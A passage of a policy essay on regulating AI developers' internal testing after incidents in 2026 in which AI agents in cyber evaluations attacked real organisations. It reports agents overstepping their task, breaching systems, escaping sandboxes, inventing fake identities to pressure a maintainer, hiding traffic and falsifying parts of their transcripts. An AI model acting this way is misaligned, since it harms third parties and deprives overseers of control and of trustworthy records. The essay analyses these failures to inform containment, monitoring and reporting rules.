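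METR's investigation was independent but limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

### Two more sets of incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

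In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

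AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began, and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

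### Why the usual remedies do not fit

A rule that punishes malicious users would not apply in these cases. Computer crime law usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and none of the testers wanted their agents to attack these targets. Other context-based rules fit much better. For example, a duty to limit an agent's permissions and monitor its actions could apply to OpenAI, which was itself the deployer, but only if the law counted an internal test as deployment.

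A rule on release would not have helped either. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so it would never have reached a release review. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been through one kind of government review, the limited launch in June, and still took part in the attack. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved in the summer's incidents had not been released to the public. That is true of the main model in the Hugging Face attack but not of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released widely at about the same time.

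The incidents also point to a problem with the tests that model-level regulation relies on, which give difficult hacking tasks to models without their usual safeguards. A law that required more of these tests without setting standards for them could cause more accidents. Abandoning the tests would leave developers and regulators knowing less about the models being released, so a duty to test needs to include containing the model during the test.

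### The case that containment failed

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to news reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say the models were following instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. Their August preprint is mainly about countries that depend on foreign AI, but they also conclude from the attack that a substantial share of the near-term risk lies in how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can improve its containment without owning a frontier model. They think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to deployment.

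Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report in *AI Governance* that Professor David Hoffman likewise sees a governance failure in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic similarly describes its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is one in which the model does not behave as its developer wants. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation because it sells the models, but the open internet connection was plainly the testers' mistake.

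OpenAI's experiments after the attack also support the containment reading. The company normally uses a second AI system to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not done so in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the monitoring would catch future attacks, because OpenAI improved its methods during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

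But the claim that the models simply followed instructions is overstated. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit particular software, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of the task. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then continued to look for a solution. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part. Woodward and Rogoyski's account relies on the disclosures and press coverage from July, before OpenAI and METR published this evidence.

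Better sandboxes may also fail against more capable models. Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, but OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws. MacCarthy and Beier think OpenAI could have contained its agents with available controls, but warn that a sufficiently capable model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can now build.

### Comparing models in the same environment

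AISI's July runs suggest that unauthorised actions depend partly on the model and not only on poor containment, because models behaved differently in the same environment. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These percentages overstate the evidence. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and the runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI points out that the prompt cannot explain every case, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

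A cleaner test would run two models with their cyber filters off in the same fully simulated environment, where an attack could not harm anyone. Nothing from one run would carry over to the next. Suppose one model completed an unrequested attack in 30% of its runs and the other in 10%.

Because the models faced the same environment, a difference in how often they completed attacks would be good evidence that the choice of model matters. But it wouldn't show whether the model with the higher rate was more willing to attack or just better at finishing an attack. A model could complete attacks in 30% of runs by attacking in 30% and always succeeding, or by attacking in 60% and succeeding half the time. Testers could distinguish these cases by counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

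OpenAI made the opposite comparison by changing the system around a model. It found that the model's likelihood of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | The cyber challenge, with open internet access | Model | Unauthorised actions in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's |
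| Anthropic, July disclosure | The false statement that there was no internet access | Model and scenario | The newest of three models stopped when it recognised a real target; the oldest continued |
| OpenAI, after the attack | The tasks | Scaffold and instructions | Tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more |

Anthropic's comparison is the weakest because each model faced a different scenario, and the company warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. OpenAI reported the largest improvement, but it tested its own product and did not say how much came from the scaffold and how much from the instructions.

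A hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that misbehave may still not be enough when a developer runs many agents. If 10% of a model's agents would compromise the infrastructure without safeguards, the reduction would leave 0.1%, or 20 agents out of 20,000. If those 20 can share what they find, the other 19,980 may soon be able to escape too. The developer would need both a better-behaved model and a secure sandbox.

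Comparisons of finished models also can't show where bad behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common as training went on. The training process had rewarded some of this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the later attack more likely. Rules that cover only deployment would not address that cause, but a duty to check for such behaviour during training could.

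### Proposals to regulate internal use

Calls to regulate what developers do with unreleased models began before the attack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined the safeguards and permissions of AI systems that companies use internally, including to automate AI research. After the attack, Toner (2026) argued in Fortune that the public had to start scrutinising what companies build in private.

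Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, Toh (2026) also argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The week before, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Toh called for a government inquiry into systemic failures as a step toward regulation.

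MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of science-based protocols for AI research. They doubt that companies will slow down voluntarily while their controls are inadequate, because each fears that a rival will get ahead. A common legal standard would reduce that pressure, at least among companies in the same country.

A rule on internal use combines parts of both approaches in the debate. It could apply to developers of highly capable models, as model-level regulation does, but base its requirements on what developers let those models do. Entity-based regulation could achieve something similar by covering a developer's conduct as a whole. The FRONTIER Act would extend outside assessments and emergency orders to internal models. But a law that bound only developers would not cover AISI, which ran its tests on its own systems, or Irregular, whose environment Anthropic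 used. Containment duties would cover more of these cases if they applied to whoever runs a test or supplies its environment.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for stronger duties to share information. California's SB 53 covers unsupervised cyberattacks but fits the incident poorly, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests harm near the law's thresholds.

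OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an essay from the legal research group LawAI, suggests that the Act may not always require such notices. The EU's code of practice asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could argue that a breach exposing limited private data was not serious enough to report.

A reporting duty is useful only if companies look for incidents. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts, months after the first incident. If every discovery brought a heavy fine, a developer might prefer not to search. A law could reduce this risk by requiring regular reviews and reserving the largest penalties for concealment. At a panel discussion, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and greater visibility into internal deployments.

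METR wants independent investigators to establish the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would examine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would fix it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced some of its drafting decisions for its report, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right to the evidence might help investigators by making them less dependent on a company's goodwill.

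IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* focuses on detecting and stopping attacks. It proposes verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure and an exchange through which AI and cloud companies would jointly detect hostile agents. It also recommends giving infrastructure operators access to the best cyber models, since developers' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Identifiers would work only if an agent could not remove them, and in AISI's test an agent concealed its traffic and invented false identities without being told to.

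### Authorisation after the first test

Some of the summer's failures began with decisions that testers did not revisit. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it was too slow to reconsider as newer ones became more capable. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after repairing a service that had been misused, but before it fully understood the misuse.

These incidents are an argument for making authorisation continuous. A test before release is not enough, because it shows only how a model behaved under one set of conditions. Under continuous authorisation, a developer would approve each combination of model, tools, network access and monitoring, and approve it again if any of these changed. Evidence that an agent had gone beyond its task would suspend the approval until somebody found the cause. Such a rule would have stopped the affected work at OpenAI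 when staff noticed unauthorised internet access in May.

Both organisations have since adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve its restart. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

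A law could make such practices compulsory, but a government could not approve each of thousands of test runs. It could instead set the conditions under which a developer may authorise its own tests, then send auditors to check the records. Those records would have to be stored where the agents could not alter them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it look as though they had run different commands. The falsification was small in scale, but an auditor who relied only on those transcripts could have missed it.
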